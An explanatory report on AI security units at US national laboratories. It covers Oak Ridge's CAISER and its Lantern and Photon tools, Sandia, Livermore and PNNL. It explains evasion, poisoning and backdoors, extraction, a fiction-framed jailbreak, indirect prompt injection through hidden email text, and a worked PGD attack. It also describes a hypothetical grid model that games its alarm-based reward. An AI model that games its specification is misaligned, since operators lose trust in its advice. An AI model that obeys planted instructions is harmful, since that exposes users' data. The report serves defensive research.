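# AI security research centers at the US national laboratories

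## What is a national laboratory, and what does AI security mean there?

The US national laboratories are 17 research laboratories of the Department of Energy. Several have groups that study how artificial intelligence (AI) systems fail and how people can attack them. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee founded a dedicated unit, the Center for AI Security Research (CAISER), in 2023. Lawrence Livermore in California, Sandia in New Mexico and Pacific Northwest in Washington State do similar work but organize it differently.

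AI security, in the narrow sense, means protecting AI systems from people who try to deceive, corrupt, steal or misuse them. Many people who worry about advanced AI fear a different danger, misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what its developers or users intended, with no attacker involved. It is hard to tell from the laboratories' own descriptions whether they also work on misalignment, partly because the words they use can cover both dangers.

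### The laboratory system

At nearly every national laboratory, the government owns the site and buildings, while a contractor hires the staff and runs the laboratory for the Energy Department. Battelle, a nonprofit research organization, runs Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) this way, according to the laboratory's website. The scientists therefore work for the contractor and are not civil servants, although most of their funding comes from the federal budget. The one exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, where federal employees do the work.

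The department's Office of Science, which pays for much of the country's basic research in physics, chemistry and computing, oversees ten of the laboratories, including Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, oversees Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia. Livermore and Los Alamos design the nuclear components of warheads, and Sandia engineers most of the rest of the weapon. Other offices of the department oversee the remaining four laboratories.

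The division between science and NNSA laboratories is not strict. Pacific Northwest is a science laboratory, but its research areas include nuclear nonproliferation, border security and cybersecurity, and Livermore, an NNSA laboratory, publishes plenty of open science. The parent office does indicate which kind of system a laboratory has most reason to worry about. An NNSA laboratory has to ask whether to trust a model near a weapons program, where there are few chances to learn from mistakes.

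Other agencies can also pay the laboratories for research, with the Energy Department's approval. A defense or homeland security agency may do this when it lacks its own specialists. Researchers at Oak Ridge may therefore build a tool for a problem unrelated to energy, and the source of funding affects what the laboratories study.

### The main kinds of attack

Most of the vocabulary of AI security comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes voluntary technical standards. Its March 2025 taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. It treats predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, separately from generative AI, which produces text,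 images or code. The attacker may want to make a system unusable, make it give wrong answers, extract private information from it or, with generative models, use it for a forbidden purpose.

NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks against AI agents, which are models that can take actions as well as answer questions, and adds a new index for them. The older categories still matter because an agent contains a model and inherits its weaknesses.

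In an **evasion** attack, the attacker changes an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. The usual example is a stop sign altered so that a car's vision system reads it as a speed limit sign. Vassilev and colleagues mention this example and another in which wearing glasses caused a system to misidentify people in a high-security setting. If a classifier *f* gives an image *x* the label *f(x)*, the attacker looks for a change *δ* such that *f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)*, keeping the size of *δ* below some limit *ε* so that a person looking at the image would notice nothing important.

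Finding *δ* is easiest for an attacker who has the model itself (a "white-box" attack). The attacker can calculate which direction of change in each pixel increases the model's error, then shift every pixel slightly in that direction. These small effects add up because an image has so many pixels. An attacker without such access (a "black-box" attack) can send in variations and watch the answers, or develop the attack on a similar model, since such attacks quite often carry over.

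In **data poisoning**, the attacker corrupts a model through its training data. For example, if a mail provider retrains its spam filter every night on messages that users have marked as wanted or unwanted, a spammer can open a few thousand accounts and mark his own advertisements as wanted, gradually teaching the filter to let them through. A worse version plants a backdoor, which makes the filter pass any message containing some odd phrase but otherwise work normally. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the backdoor because the testers would have to guess the phrase.

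In an **extraction** attack, the attacker seeks information, either the training data or the model. A person might type the opening of a private letter into a chatbot and get back the rest, including a telephone number, because the letter was in the training data. Membership inference reveals only whether a particular record was in the training data, but even that can be harmful if the data came from the patients of a psychiatric clinic. To steal a model, a competitor could send a paid translation service a million sentences and train a copy on the replies. An attacker may also want a copy to practice evasion attacks on.

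A **jailbreak** is an input that gets a language model to do what its safety training is meant to prevent. For example, when a chatbot refuses to explain how to start a stolen car, the user might ask for a scene in a novel in which an old thief teaches an apprentice. The model already has the knowledge, and the fictional request gets around the training that was supposed to stop the model from sharing it.

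**Attacks on agents.** NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent as at least one generative model plus software that gives the model tools for taking a range of actions. The characteristic attack on agents is indirect prompt injection, which *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes as an attack through instructions embedded in content the agent retrieves, such as a document, a support ticket or a web page. For example, a woman might ask an assistant to sort her inbox, unaware that one message contains an order, in white text on a white background, to forward last month's invoices to a stranger. A chatbot fooled this way might give a strange answer, but an agent has tools and might send the invoices. The model is vulnerable because it receives its instructions and the content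 it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

### Four ways for one model to fail

An AI system can fail without being attacked. For example, a model might advise the operators of a regional power grid, using sensor measurements, weather forecasts and maintenance notes to recommend actions such as starting a reserve generator or moving power from one line to another. If it recommends an action that overloads a line one hot afternoon, the mistake could have at least four quite different causes.

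An attacker outside the utility has falsified the readings from a few sensors, so a heavily loaded line looks nearly idle and the model sends more power through it. Slipping an instruction into a maintenance note could have the same effect.

In the *malicious user* case, an employee with a grudge asks the model which power line to overload to black out the city, and the model answers. Nobody has tampered with the model, and its answer may be accurate. If the model refuses at first and he gets it to answer with further prompts, he has used a jailbreak, so this case overlaps with the previous one.

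In an ordinary error, the model underestimates how much electricity people will use because the heat is worse than anything in its training data. So far as a model can have a goal, this one had the right goal but wasn't capable enough to achieve it.

*Misalignment.* The developers wanted a model that prevents overloads, but in training they rewarded it for keeping the number of overload alarms low. The model has learned to recommend changes that keep the alarms from going off, including some that leave the line as hot as before. Researchers use the term specification gaming when a model does well on the measure it was trained on without achieving what its developers intended.

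In all four cases, an operator would see a bad recommendation on a screen that afternoon, but the remedies have little in common. Authenticated sensors would stop the false readings but not the employee, whose access is the problem. More data from heat waves should reduce the ordinary error, but it would not fix the misaligned model, and a more capable version of that model might become better at keeping alarms quiet. This difference in remedies is the main reason to distinguish misalignment from error, even though in practice it can be very hard to tell whether a model has learned the wrong goal or has learned the right one badly.

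Official documents define AI security differently. Vassilev and colleagues leave out flaws that cause failures without an adversary. Their index lists "misaligned outputs" among attacks, so the phrase there refers to something an attacker causes. Ten months later, NIST's request for information on agents covered adversarial attacks and deliberately planted backdoors, but also the risk that an uncompromised model may threaten a system's security by gaming its specification or pursuing misaligned objectives. Under this broader definition, some misalignment is a security problem. A laboratory that says it does "AI security" could mean either definition.

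In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency drew a sharper distinction in guidance for companies that train and test agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break the limits set for it and that neither its operator nor an adversary told it to take. The AI is the source of a control incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system. An agent that follows a planted instruction or a backdoor falls outside the definition because somebody instructed it.

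This is close to misalignment but not identical to it. The definition depends on what the agent did and who told it to, not on the agent's goals. An agent that exceeded its limits through incompetence alone would meet the definition, while the grid model that quietly gives slanted advice without exceeding its permissions probably would not.

Nearly the same fourfold division also appears outside work on power grids. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 people, lists attacks on AI systems alongside harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

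The laboratories often prefer a broader word, assurance. AI assurance means producing evidence that a system will work as required, whether or not anyone attacks it. PNNL describes its assurance research as covering failures caused by flaws in design and development as well as the malicious activities of adversaries. Misalignment could count as a design flaw, and a reward for silent alarms surely would. But PNNL's description does not mention misalignment, and a research program could fit the description while studying only sensor noise and doctored images. One has to look at what the researchers tested to find out whether a project deals with misalignment.

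### Security of AI, and AI for security

People also confuse security *of* AI, which protects a model, with AI *for* security, which uses a model to protect something else, such as a computer network or a border crossing. The two need different experiments, and success in one is little evidence of success in the other.

*AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, gives good examples of AI for security. Defenders use AI to analyze network traffic and look for vulnerabilities in source code. Attackers use it too. In a June 2026 incident, an attacker had several AI agents test malicious code against different security products to find out what would escape detection. The AI model is not the target of the attack in any of these examples.

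Laboratory publicity tends to group AI security research with the use of AI for national security. PNNL's page on artificial intelligence, for example, lists threat detection, the analysis of online signals and assurance for high-consequence systems in a single sentence about what AI contributes to national security. Only the assurance work is about whether the AI itself deserves trust. Counting everything on such a page as AI security research would greatly overstate how much of it there is.

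Some projects involve both categories. A utility that uses a model to detect intruders on its network is using AI for security. If an intruder then gets past the model by making his traffic look like routine maintenance, he has carried out an evasion attack, and defending against it is security of AI. A useful test is what the researchers measured. If they report how many intruders the model caught, they were studying a security tool, whereas a report on how easily someone could fool the model is research on the security of AI.

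### Why recent pages say "Super Intelligence"

Laboratory pages from late 2026 are also harder to follow because the federal term for AI changed. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". This applies to official correspondence, websites, reports and similar material. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order does not change existing laws, regulations, contracts or grants.

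The order gives the new term, "superintelligence" (SI), the existing legal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems, such as spam filters, that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. In the AI industry, the word typically means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). A laboratory project on "SI security" may have nothing to do with superintelligence in that sense.

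Usage is still mixed. Giella found that an Energy Department announcement of research awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science" listed 12 Office of Science projects, half of which had "AI" in their names. PNNL's headlines from October 2026 use "SI-powered" for grid planning and "SI-driven" for battery manufacturing, but the main text on the same page still uses "AI" throughout.

The NIST office that tests commercial models for the government also appears to have been renamed. It issued the request for information on agents as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The October guidance refers to a NIST Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

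## Which laboratories have a unit for AI security, and how is it organised?

Oak Ridge has a dedicated AI security center, CAISER, though it is less clearly defined than its name suggests. Livermore, Sandia and Pacific Northwest spread their AI security work across research programs, divisions and individual projects, so it is hard to tell who runs it and how many people work on it.

### How Oak Ridge's center began

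Oak Ridge had worked on AI for more than four decades before it founded CAISER. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Turning AI into something we can trust* traces the history to 1979, when the laboratory's mathematicians and scientists started the Oak Ridge Applied Artificial Intelligence Project to find out what AI could do for scientific research. In 2012 the laboratory introduced Titan, an early supercomputer built around graphics processors, the chips that later drove the growth of AI. Its successors include Frontier, the first machine to perform more than a quintillion calculations a second. In 2023 the laboratory presented CAISER as an expansion of its long-standing research initiative, Artificial Intelligence for Science and National Security.

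The center grew out of a concern that arose in medical work. Edmon Begoli, its founding director, described its origins in April 2024 to the Defense Writers Group (2024), a forum where journalists question people who work on national security. Around 2017, he was a principal investigator on a project for the Department of Veterans Affairs, which keeps veterans' health records and a very large biobank at Oak Ridge. His team trained models on these data to study cancer and prevent suicide.

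Begoli faced two problems that nobody around him could solve. First, outsiders might be able to reconstruct patients' data from a trained model, so the team did not share its models. Second, it was normal practice in medicine to download a model from elsewhere, such as a university hospital, and run it on one's own patients, but Begoli had no way of checking whether someone had poisoned the model to fail at a chosen moment. He recalled that perhaps two or three people were thinking about poisoning in 2017, which must be too low, since computer scientists had published attacks of this kind years earlier.

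Begoli and his colleagues began forming the center at the start of 2023. That June, Oak Ridge held a workshop on adversarial AI with the Department of Homeland Security's Science and Technology Directorate and the Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute, a federally funded research center. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Workshops Convene on Complex Homeland Security Challenges* (2023) puts the attendance at more than 80 experts, including some from the European Union and Japan. Four Pacific Northwest staff members attended.

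CAISER officially launched in September 2023, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI researchers are challenging the science behind securing AI systems*. A month later, President Biden's executive order on AI gave the Energy Department a part in testing AI for safety and security. The order therefore did not lead to CAISER's creation, though Begoli called the timing fortunate.

### Tasks, leaders and partners

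In Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL launches Center for AI Security Research*, the laboratory gave the center four tasks:

- basic and applied research into the vulnerabilities of AI and the national security threats related to it
- ways to test how robust AI tools and products are
- strategic reports and scientific studies, written with industry and national security partners
- education for the public, policymakers and the national security community

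The reports and the public education are closer to what a think tank does than to laboratory science.

Oak Ridge also chose four initial domains in which it already had specialists: cybersecurity, biometrics (recognizing people by their faces or other bodily features), geospatial intelligence (drawing conclusions from satellite images and maps) and nuclear nonproliferation. Models in these fields often do classification, such as deciding whether a file is malicious or whether a face matches a passport. Evasion and poisoning are the obvious ways to attack such models.

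The announcement also mentioned deepfakes, which are realistic but synthetic images, recordings or videos. In this case, AI is used to attack people. Amir Sadovnik, the center's research lead, said in GovCIO Media's *Energy Lab Officials Highlight Importance of AI Security* that the center was asking both how to make AI secure and how people could be secure from what AI can do.

Sadovnik was one of the center's founders. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Dr. Amir Sadovnik* describes him as a senior research scientist who leads projects on AI risk, adversarial AI and the vulnerabilities of language models, and previously an assistant professor at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville. Begoli was head of Oak Ridge's Advanced Intelligent Systems section when the center opened. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Advanced Intelligent Systems Section* lists a biometrics group and another whose work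 includes trying to keep AI-based cyber defenses robust against attack, so his section already worked in areas close to two of the center's first four domains.

The two men told the Defense Writers Group that the center's main service to other agencies was red teaming, which means testing a system by acting as an attacker. Begoli preferred the name "AI vulnerability research." His researchers check attacks from the scientific literature, because in his experience some only half work, and turn the ones that work into experiments on models. He also wanted to establish AI security as its own science, with something like the degrees and centers of excellence that cybersecurity already has.

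Begoli saw the center as sitting between universities, companies and government. A company tests its own products for its own customers, and a university may have little interest in applications. A laboratory that serves several agencies can apply what it learns at one to the others, which Sadovnik described as one of its big goals. For instance, a trick that hides a vehicle from an Air Force model might also work on a border camera.

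Begoli complained that nobody was systematically examining the claim that AI could end humanity, and he wanted the center to help quantify the threat, with philosophers and psychologists taking part. Sadovnik listed misalignment as one of four sources of new threats but said it was "not our main focus." The center also organized a day-long AI summit at Oak Ridge for 40 researchers and guests, with technical talks on subjects such as face recognition in the morning and a more philosophical discussion of the nature of AI in the afternoon.

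At the launch, Oak Ridge named the Homeland Security directorate from the June workshop and the Air Force Research Laboratory's Information Directorate as its two federal partners. Vanderbilt University joined them in May 2024. According to Vanderbilt's *Tennessee institutions partner to develop dependable AI for national security applications* (2024), the partners want to make sure AI systems keep working in hostile conditions, test them at large scale in realistic settings, and give decision-makers enough confidence to adopt them quickly.

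The partnership first studied the Air Force's autonomous vehicles, such as the X-62A VISTA, an experimental fighter aircraft that had recently flown the Secretary of the Air Force through simulated combat maneuvers without human intervention. Vanderbilt contributed experience with machines that combine physical parts and learning software, and Oak Ridge contributed computing power and expertise in AI security. They planned to produce the evidence Air Force systems need for a Continuous Authorization to Operate, the Defense Department's standing permission to run a system. This is assurance work as described in the previous section, but the third aim creates pressure for a favorable result because the customer wants to adopt the technology quickly.

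### What had changed by 2026

The center's 2026 page, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, lists four "research pillars" in place of the four tasks in the launch text. The page still includes vulnerability research and testing. The testing now runs on Frontier, and the center has two tools for finding weaknesses, Photon and Lantern.

One new pillar is the "end-to-end" assessment, in which researchers examine the model, its hardware and software, the sources of its data and the people around it. This broad scope makes sense because an attacker who can corrupt a sensor or bribe an operator doesn't need an evasion attack. The other new pillar is TinyML, machine learning compact enough to run on a microcontroller, for places where power and connections are scarce. It relates to AI security because Oak Ridge wants these models to withstand attack, although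 building small models is not strictly security work.

Strategic reports and public education are missing from the pillars. Autonomous systems such as drones, vehicles and robots have replaced biometrics as one of the four domains, although biometric systems are still listed among the kinds of AI for which the researchers look for new attacks. Deepfakes are not mentioned, though in late 2024 they were one of the center's three research topics, alongside poisoning and evasion. Existential threats and alignment, which Begoli and Sadovnik had discussed with reporters, are also absent.

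Together, the changes shift the center's stated mission from the effects of AI on society to whether a government customer can depend on a particular system. The move to autonomous vehicles fits the work with Vanderbilt and the Air Force.

A web page is a weak guide to the staff's daily work, and some of the work missing from this one may well continue. GovCIO Media's *Inside Oak Ridge National Lab's Pioneer Approach to AI* describes the center when security assessments and TinyML were already its two key innovations. Begoli's team was then still teaching the public about AI, from high school students to senior citizens.

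In January, Oak Ridge National Laboratory posted a job advertisement, *Managing Director for CAISER* (2026), for someone to lead business development, find partners among federal agencies and contractors, and help negotiate contracts. Candidates needed seven to ten years or more of experience in business development, partnerships or program management, and a deep understanding of AI. Familiarity with AI security was preferred but not required. The center evidently has to find customers for its research, and it most wants to reach people in defense, intelligence and homeland security.

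### Where the center sits within Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge does not give CAISER's staff size, budget or reporting line on the center's page or in the launch announcement. The whole laboratory employs more than 7,000 people. The 40 people at the AI summit included guests, so that figure is not a count of CAISER's staff.

The evidence about who CAISER reports to is only indirect. The head of the laboratory's National Security Sciences directorate and Prasanna Balaprakash, who directed the laboratory's AI programs, both spoke for the center at its launch. A year later, the laboratory described CAISER as the part of Balaprakash's AI Initiative that deals with security. The center could report to either of them or to both.

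Oak Ridge National Laboratory also has a Secure Artificial Intelligence Research group, which covers almost the same subject as CAISER. An advertisement for a group leader places it within the laboratory's Cyber Resilience and Intelligence Division. The leader hires and manages researchers, controls the group's budget and writes proposals to sponsors, who include the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The advertisement does not mention CAISER.

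The most likely explanation is that groups like this one employ the researchers, while CAISER coordinates their work and presents it publicly under one name. If so, even an official headcount for the center would be hard to interpret, because the same person could count as a member of both the center and a division.

### Livermore: one subject area in an institute

Livermore's nearest equivalent is "Safe and Responsible AI," a subject area within its Data Science Institute. AI safety is only one of the institute's concerns, since its mission is to "enable excellence in data science research and applications" across the laboratory (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2025).

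Bhavya Kailkhura, a staff scientist, leads the subject area. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Shaping the future of responsible AI for national security and scientific discovery*, he sits on the institute's council and also belongs to the laboratory's Center for Applied Scientific Computing. He first came to Livermore as an intern in 2015, after doctoral research on how to make reliable decisions when some of the data are corrupt or deliberately deceptive, which is roughly the poisoning problem. His team now works with specialists in materials science, biology and energetics (the science of explosives and propellants).

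Kailkhura divides the risks of AI into intentional ones, such as an adversary attacking a system or poisoning its data, and unintentional ones, such as users causing problems because they misunderstand how a system works or where it is likely to fail. This is broader than CAISER's scope in 2026. It includes, for example, a chemist who trusts a model's prediction about a new explosive when its training data included nothing similar.

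The subject area seems to be a way to bring together researchers who hold posts elsewhere in the laboratory. Livermore's profile of Kailkhura doesn't give the area's founding year, staff size or budget, or any reporting line beyond the institute.

People elsewhere at Livermore also work on AI safety. After Biden's executive order, representatives of the institute and the AI Innovation Incubator worked with the laboratory's leaders to supply the Energy Department with research results and strategies on AI safety (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2023). The laboratory also publishes research on how robust models are, and has hosted a workshop on AI safety for laboratories, universities and companies.

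### Sandia: a research campaign with an end date

Sandia started earlier than Oak Ridge and organised its work differently. Its Trusted AI Strategic Initiative coordinates a series of research projects and is planned to run from fiscal year 2020 to fiscal year 2025. In *Sandia's Trusted Artificial Intelligence Strategic Initiative*, Feddema (2021) explained to an audience at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission why Sandia could not simply borrow its methods from industry. Internet companies have vast amounts of data and most of their mistakes do little harm, whereas Sandia may have very few examples to learn from, as when it looks for counterfeit or aging parts in the nuclear deterrent. An enemy may also hold back its best tactics until a war begins, so no training data could include them.

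The campaign had three branches: the mathematical foundations of AI, efficient and secure systems, and usability and trust. Attacks by adversaries were a modest part of it, listed as one of ten research needs on Feddema's timeline alongside topics such as learning from limited data and running AI on new kinds of hardware. Of three projects he highlighted from 2021, one aimed to detect tampering with models that learn from a continuous stream of data. The other two dealt with uncertain predictions and with sparse, noisy data, which are problems even without an attacker.

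Feddema also reported that in fiscal year 2021, 126 projects at Sandia had a significant focus on AI or made significant use of it, up from 80 with a significant AI focus the year before. The 126 projects made up 28 percent of those that the laboratory financed through Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD), money that a laboratory may spend on research of its own choosing. These figures cover AI of every kind and would include a project that used machine learning to design a better material, so they do not measure the size of the Trusted AI initiative. Feddema gave neither a budget nor a staff number for the initiative.

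The initiative was still running in July 2025. *A Systems Perspective on Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a notice from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), announced a talk by David Stracuzzi, who led the initiative and managed Sandia's Machine Intelligence and Visualization Department. By then the work included developing a certification process for AI-based systems. Fiscal year 2025 ended that September, and it is unclear whether Sandia extended the initiative, replaced it or let it finish.

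Sandia National Laboratories' general page on AI, *Artificial Intelligence at Sandia*, divides what it calls the laboratory's groundbreaking work into "secure AI," computing co-design (developing hardware and software together) and scientific machine learning. Another version of the page has "trusted AI" instead of "secure AI." That version is probably older, because its news list lacks the three newest items. Sandia may have changed its priorities or only its vocabulary, but "secure" sounds more like protection against attackers, whereas the 2021 campaign was mostly about mathematics and limited data.

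### Pacific Northwest: a center for all of AI

The Center for AI @PNNL resembles CAISER in name and age but has a much wider remit. Cosmic Log's *Pacific Northwest National Lab creates a new AI center* (2023) reported the announcement on 14 December 2023, about three months after CAISER's launch. The center was meant to advance the use of AI in the laboratory's traditional fields. According to GeekWire, its mission also included training staff and bringing AI into daily operations.

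SoS-VO's *PNNL Creates Center for Artificial Intelligence*, a summary on a website for cybersecurity researchers, lists methods to keep AI secure and trustworthy as a priority of the new center, in support of Biden's order. Security is now less prominent in Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's own description of the center. Its page, *Center for AI @PNNL*, lists four core activities: advancing AI research, building a skilled workforce, supporting projects that use AI, and coordinating partnerships and communications. None of them is specifically about protecting AI from attack. The page gives much more space to the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's program for speeding up research with AI.

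Pacific Northwest National Laboratory lists Court Corley as the center's director, Quentin Kreilmann as deputy director and Cahley Jaekel as operations lead. Corley is the laboratory's chief scientist for AI and works in its AI and Data Analytics Division. He specializes in data science and biosurveillance, and Kreilmann specializes in AI strategy, adoption and governance. The laboratory publishes no budget or staff number on the center's pages. When the center launched, it was to coordinate hundreds of scientists who already worked on AI projects throughout the laboratory, most of whom presumably did not work on security.

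Pacific Northwest does work comparable to CAISER's outside the center, and some of it is older than the center. In June 2023 Nell Byler, a researcher at the laboratory, gave Homeland Security officials a presentation on a project that measured how well models combining several kinds of image data withstood natural and adversarial corruption of the images. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Trusted and Responsible Artificial Intelligence* describes a project to predict how a model's performance will change in real use, identify as many of the ways it could fail as possible, and explain its behavior. This project is closer to CAISER's work than any of the center's core activities are, although the description is about assurance in general and does not mention attackers.

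### Other laboratories

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Signature Institutional Commitment* describes a laboratory-wide AI investment program of the same name. The program focuses on developing generative models for the laboratory's missions and on Venado, a supercomputer optimized for AI, so it is not an equivalent of CAISER. Los Alamos may still do AI security research under another heading.

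Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York has a team for trustworthy AI. Its mission, as stated in the laboratory's *Trustworthy AI*, is to advance the responsible development and use of AI, and the team tries to make systems interpretable, robust and fair. Robustness may include resistance to attack, but the stated mission does not refer to adversaries. The team contributes to projects in fields including materials science, high energy physics and biology.

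It is unclear whether the National Laboratory of the Rockies, an energy laboratory in Colorado that was called the National Renewable Energy Laboratory until late 2025, has a unit for AI security.

| Unit | Year | Status | Stated scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Security Research (Oak Ridge) | 2023 | Active; sought a managing director in January 2026 | Finding weaknesses in AI systems, testing them and hardening them against attack |
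| Safe and Responsible AI (Livermore) | Not stated | Subject area within the Data Science Institute | Intentional attacks and unintentional failures |
| Trusted AI Strategic Initiative (Sandia) | About 2020 | Active in July 2025; original plan ended with fiscal year 2025 | Mathematical foundations, efficient and secure systems, usability and trust |
| Center for AI @PNNL (Pacific Northwest) | 2023 | Active | All AI research and its use in science, energy and national security |
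| Trusted and Responsible AI (Pacific Northwest) | Not stated | Project; present status unclear | Real-world performance, modes of failure and explanation of models |
| Trustworthy AI (Brookhaven) | Not stated | Research team | Interpretability, robustness and fairness |
| Signature Institutional Commitment to AI (Los Alamos) | Not stated | Investment program | Generative models for the laboratory's missions; not a security unit |

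## How do Oak Ridge's tools find weaknesses in AI models?

Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) has built two tools for attacking AI models. With Lantern, a person adjusts a single image until a vision model gets it wrong. Photon uses a supercomputer to send a model tens of thousands of jailbreak prompts an hour. CAISER's researchers have explained in some detail how Lantern works but have published much less about Photon, although its search method comes from an older program described in a full technical paper. Neither tool has produced much public data, so the best measurements come from papers that CAISER staff and their colleagues wrote on other subjects.

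### Why Lantern works on one image at a time

In *Lantern*, Young, Brogan and colleagues (2025) argue that the experiments usually used to measure evasion attacks are a poor guide to what an attacker would do. Researchers run an attack on a large set of images and calculate the attack success rate, which is the share of images the model then gets wrong. Academic journals expect experiments of this size because the results are statistically significant.

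One example is a man who doesn't want a face recognition system to match his photograph with another one of him in a database. A human guard must still recognize him in the altered photograph and see no sign of tampering. The attack only has to work on his photograph, not on those of thousands of strangers, so he would try it, look at the result, change a setting and try again until the system failed to match it and the picture looked right.

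Suppose an attack with fixed settings defeats the system on 30 photographs out of 100. An attacker's chance of success could be higher than 30 percent, because he can test as many settings as he likes before he submits anything, and one of them may well work on his face. The rate can also overstate the danger if most of the 30 altered photographs are so speckled that any guard would notice.

This is a good argument against relying on success rates alone, but not against measuring them. Fooling a model once proves that it can be done, but doesn't show which of two models is safer or whether a defense has helped. A laboratory that tests systems for government customers has to answer such questions. Young and colleagues seem to accept this, since they suggest connecting Lantern to Armory, another testing package, to give users more quantitative results.

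### Projected gradient descent, with two pixels

Both examples in the Lantern article use projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard evasion attack for someone who has the model itself. PGD shifts every pixel a little in the direction that increases the model's error, over and over, and after each step it trims any change that has grown too large:

*xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )*

Here *xₜ* is the image after *t* steps, and *L* is a number that rises as the model gets closer to the answer the attacker wants. For each pixel, the gradient *∇L* gives how quickly *L* would rise if that pixel became brighter. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel moves up or down by the same amount, *α*. The last operation is the projection, *Π*, which in its most common version pulls back any pixel that has moved more than *ε* from its original value.

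Suppose a model classifies a two-pixel image by calculating the score *s = 3a − 2b − 0.58*, where *a* and *b* are the brightness of the pixels from 0 to 1. It answers "minivan" if *s* is positive and "sports car" if *s* is negative. The attacker wants to lower *s*, so *L = −s*. The gradient of *L* is (−3, 2), so he darkens the first pixel and brightens the second. He takes steps of *α* = 0.02 and allows a total change of *ε* = 0.03.

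| Stage | *a* | *b* | *s* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.12 | minivan |
| After the first step | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.02 | minivan |
| Second step, before projection | 0.46 | 0.44 | −0.08 | sports car |
| Second step, after projection | 0.47 | 0.43 | −0.03 | sports car |

Each pixel has moved by 0.03, or about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The score has fallen by 0.15, which is 0.03 × (3 + 2). A small color photograph has about 150,000 pixel values instead of two, so an attacker can often succeed with a much smaller change to each.

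In this toy model the gradient is the same everywhere, so a single step of 0.03, which is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), would have worked just as well. In a real network the gradient changes as the image changes, so a direction that helps at first may stop helping halfway. Unlike FGSM, PGD recalculates the gradient at each step and can change direction when that happens.

Other limits on the size of the change use the *L₁* distance, which adds up the changes to all the pixels, or the *L₂* distance, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. A limit on *L₁* favors large changes to a few pixels over small changes to many.

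### What Lantern adds to existing attacks

Young and colleagues took most of their attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source library with more than 30 evasion attacks. The library works with models from all the major machine learning frameworks. They added an interface that runs in a web browser, where the user can change an attack and immediately see the result.

Lantern lets the user draw a mask on the image, and the attack may change only the pixels inside it. This makes the test more realistic for physical attacks, since someone who wants to fool a roadside camera can put a sticker on a car but can't alter the sky behind it. Adding the mask to an attack takes very little programming. The developer only has to define a new attack that inherits its mathematics from ART's version of PGD and its drawing tool from Lantern.

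Lantern also builds most of its controls automatically. It inspects an attack's code to find its settings and their default values, then creates a suitable input box for each setting. According to the article, researchers publish new attacks almost daily, so a workbench that needed a new screen for every attack would soon be out of date.

In the first example, the user loads ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and uploads a picture of a minivan. The user chooses the masked version of PGD, draws the mask over the bumper, picks "sports car" as the answer the model should give and runs the attack. Lantern displays the original image, the altered image and the difference between them.

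The article contradicts itself about the result. Young and colleagues call the attack successful because the model classifies the altered image as a minivan, but the original image showed a minivan and the target was a sports car, so that classification would mean the attack failed. They probably meant to write "sports car."

The face recognition example uses a model called ArcFace, which measures the distance between two faces. Here *L* is that distance, and the attacker tries to increase it. With PGD's default settings, any *ε* above 0.1 made the image visibly noisy enough to arouse suspicion. The researchers then adjusted the settings in the interface, including switching from the *L₂* to the *L₁* distance, and got a subtler image that worked better.

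Young and colleagues' main claim, that attacks tailored to one case may be much more effective than generic ones, is plausible, but these demonstrations don't test it. They don't compare a person using Lantern with a program that tries the same settings automatically. The program could try hundreds of combinations while the person tried five, but the person can see when a picture looks wrong. It would be useful to know how much that helps.

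### Hiding one object from a caption

*Hiding-in-Plain-Sight (HiPS) Attack on CLIP for Targetted Object Removal from Images* (Daw, Chung and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements of PGD. The four researchers, all at Oak Ridge, included Amir Sadovnik, CAISER's research lead. They wanted an attack that the victim would be unlikely to notice. If a captioning program describes a dog on a bench as an airplane, somebody will probably investigate, whereas a caption that mentions only the bench would arouse no suspicion.

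The attack uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP turns a picture or a phrase into a list of numbers, and a picture and a phrase that match get similar lists. Let *S* be the similarity between the picture and a word. To hide the dog, the attacker uses PGD to increase

*L = −λ₁ S(dog) + λ₂ S(bench)*

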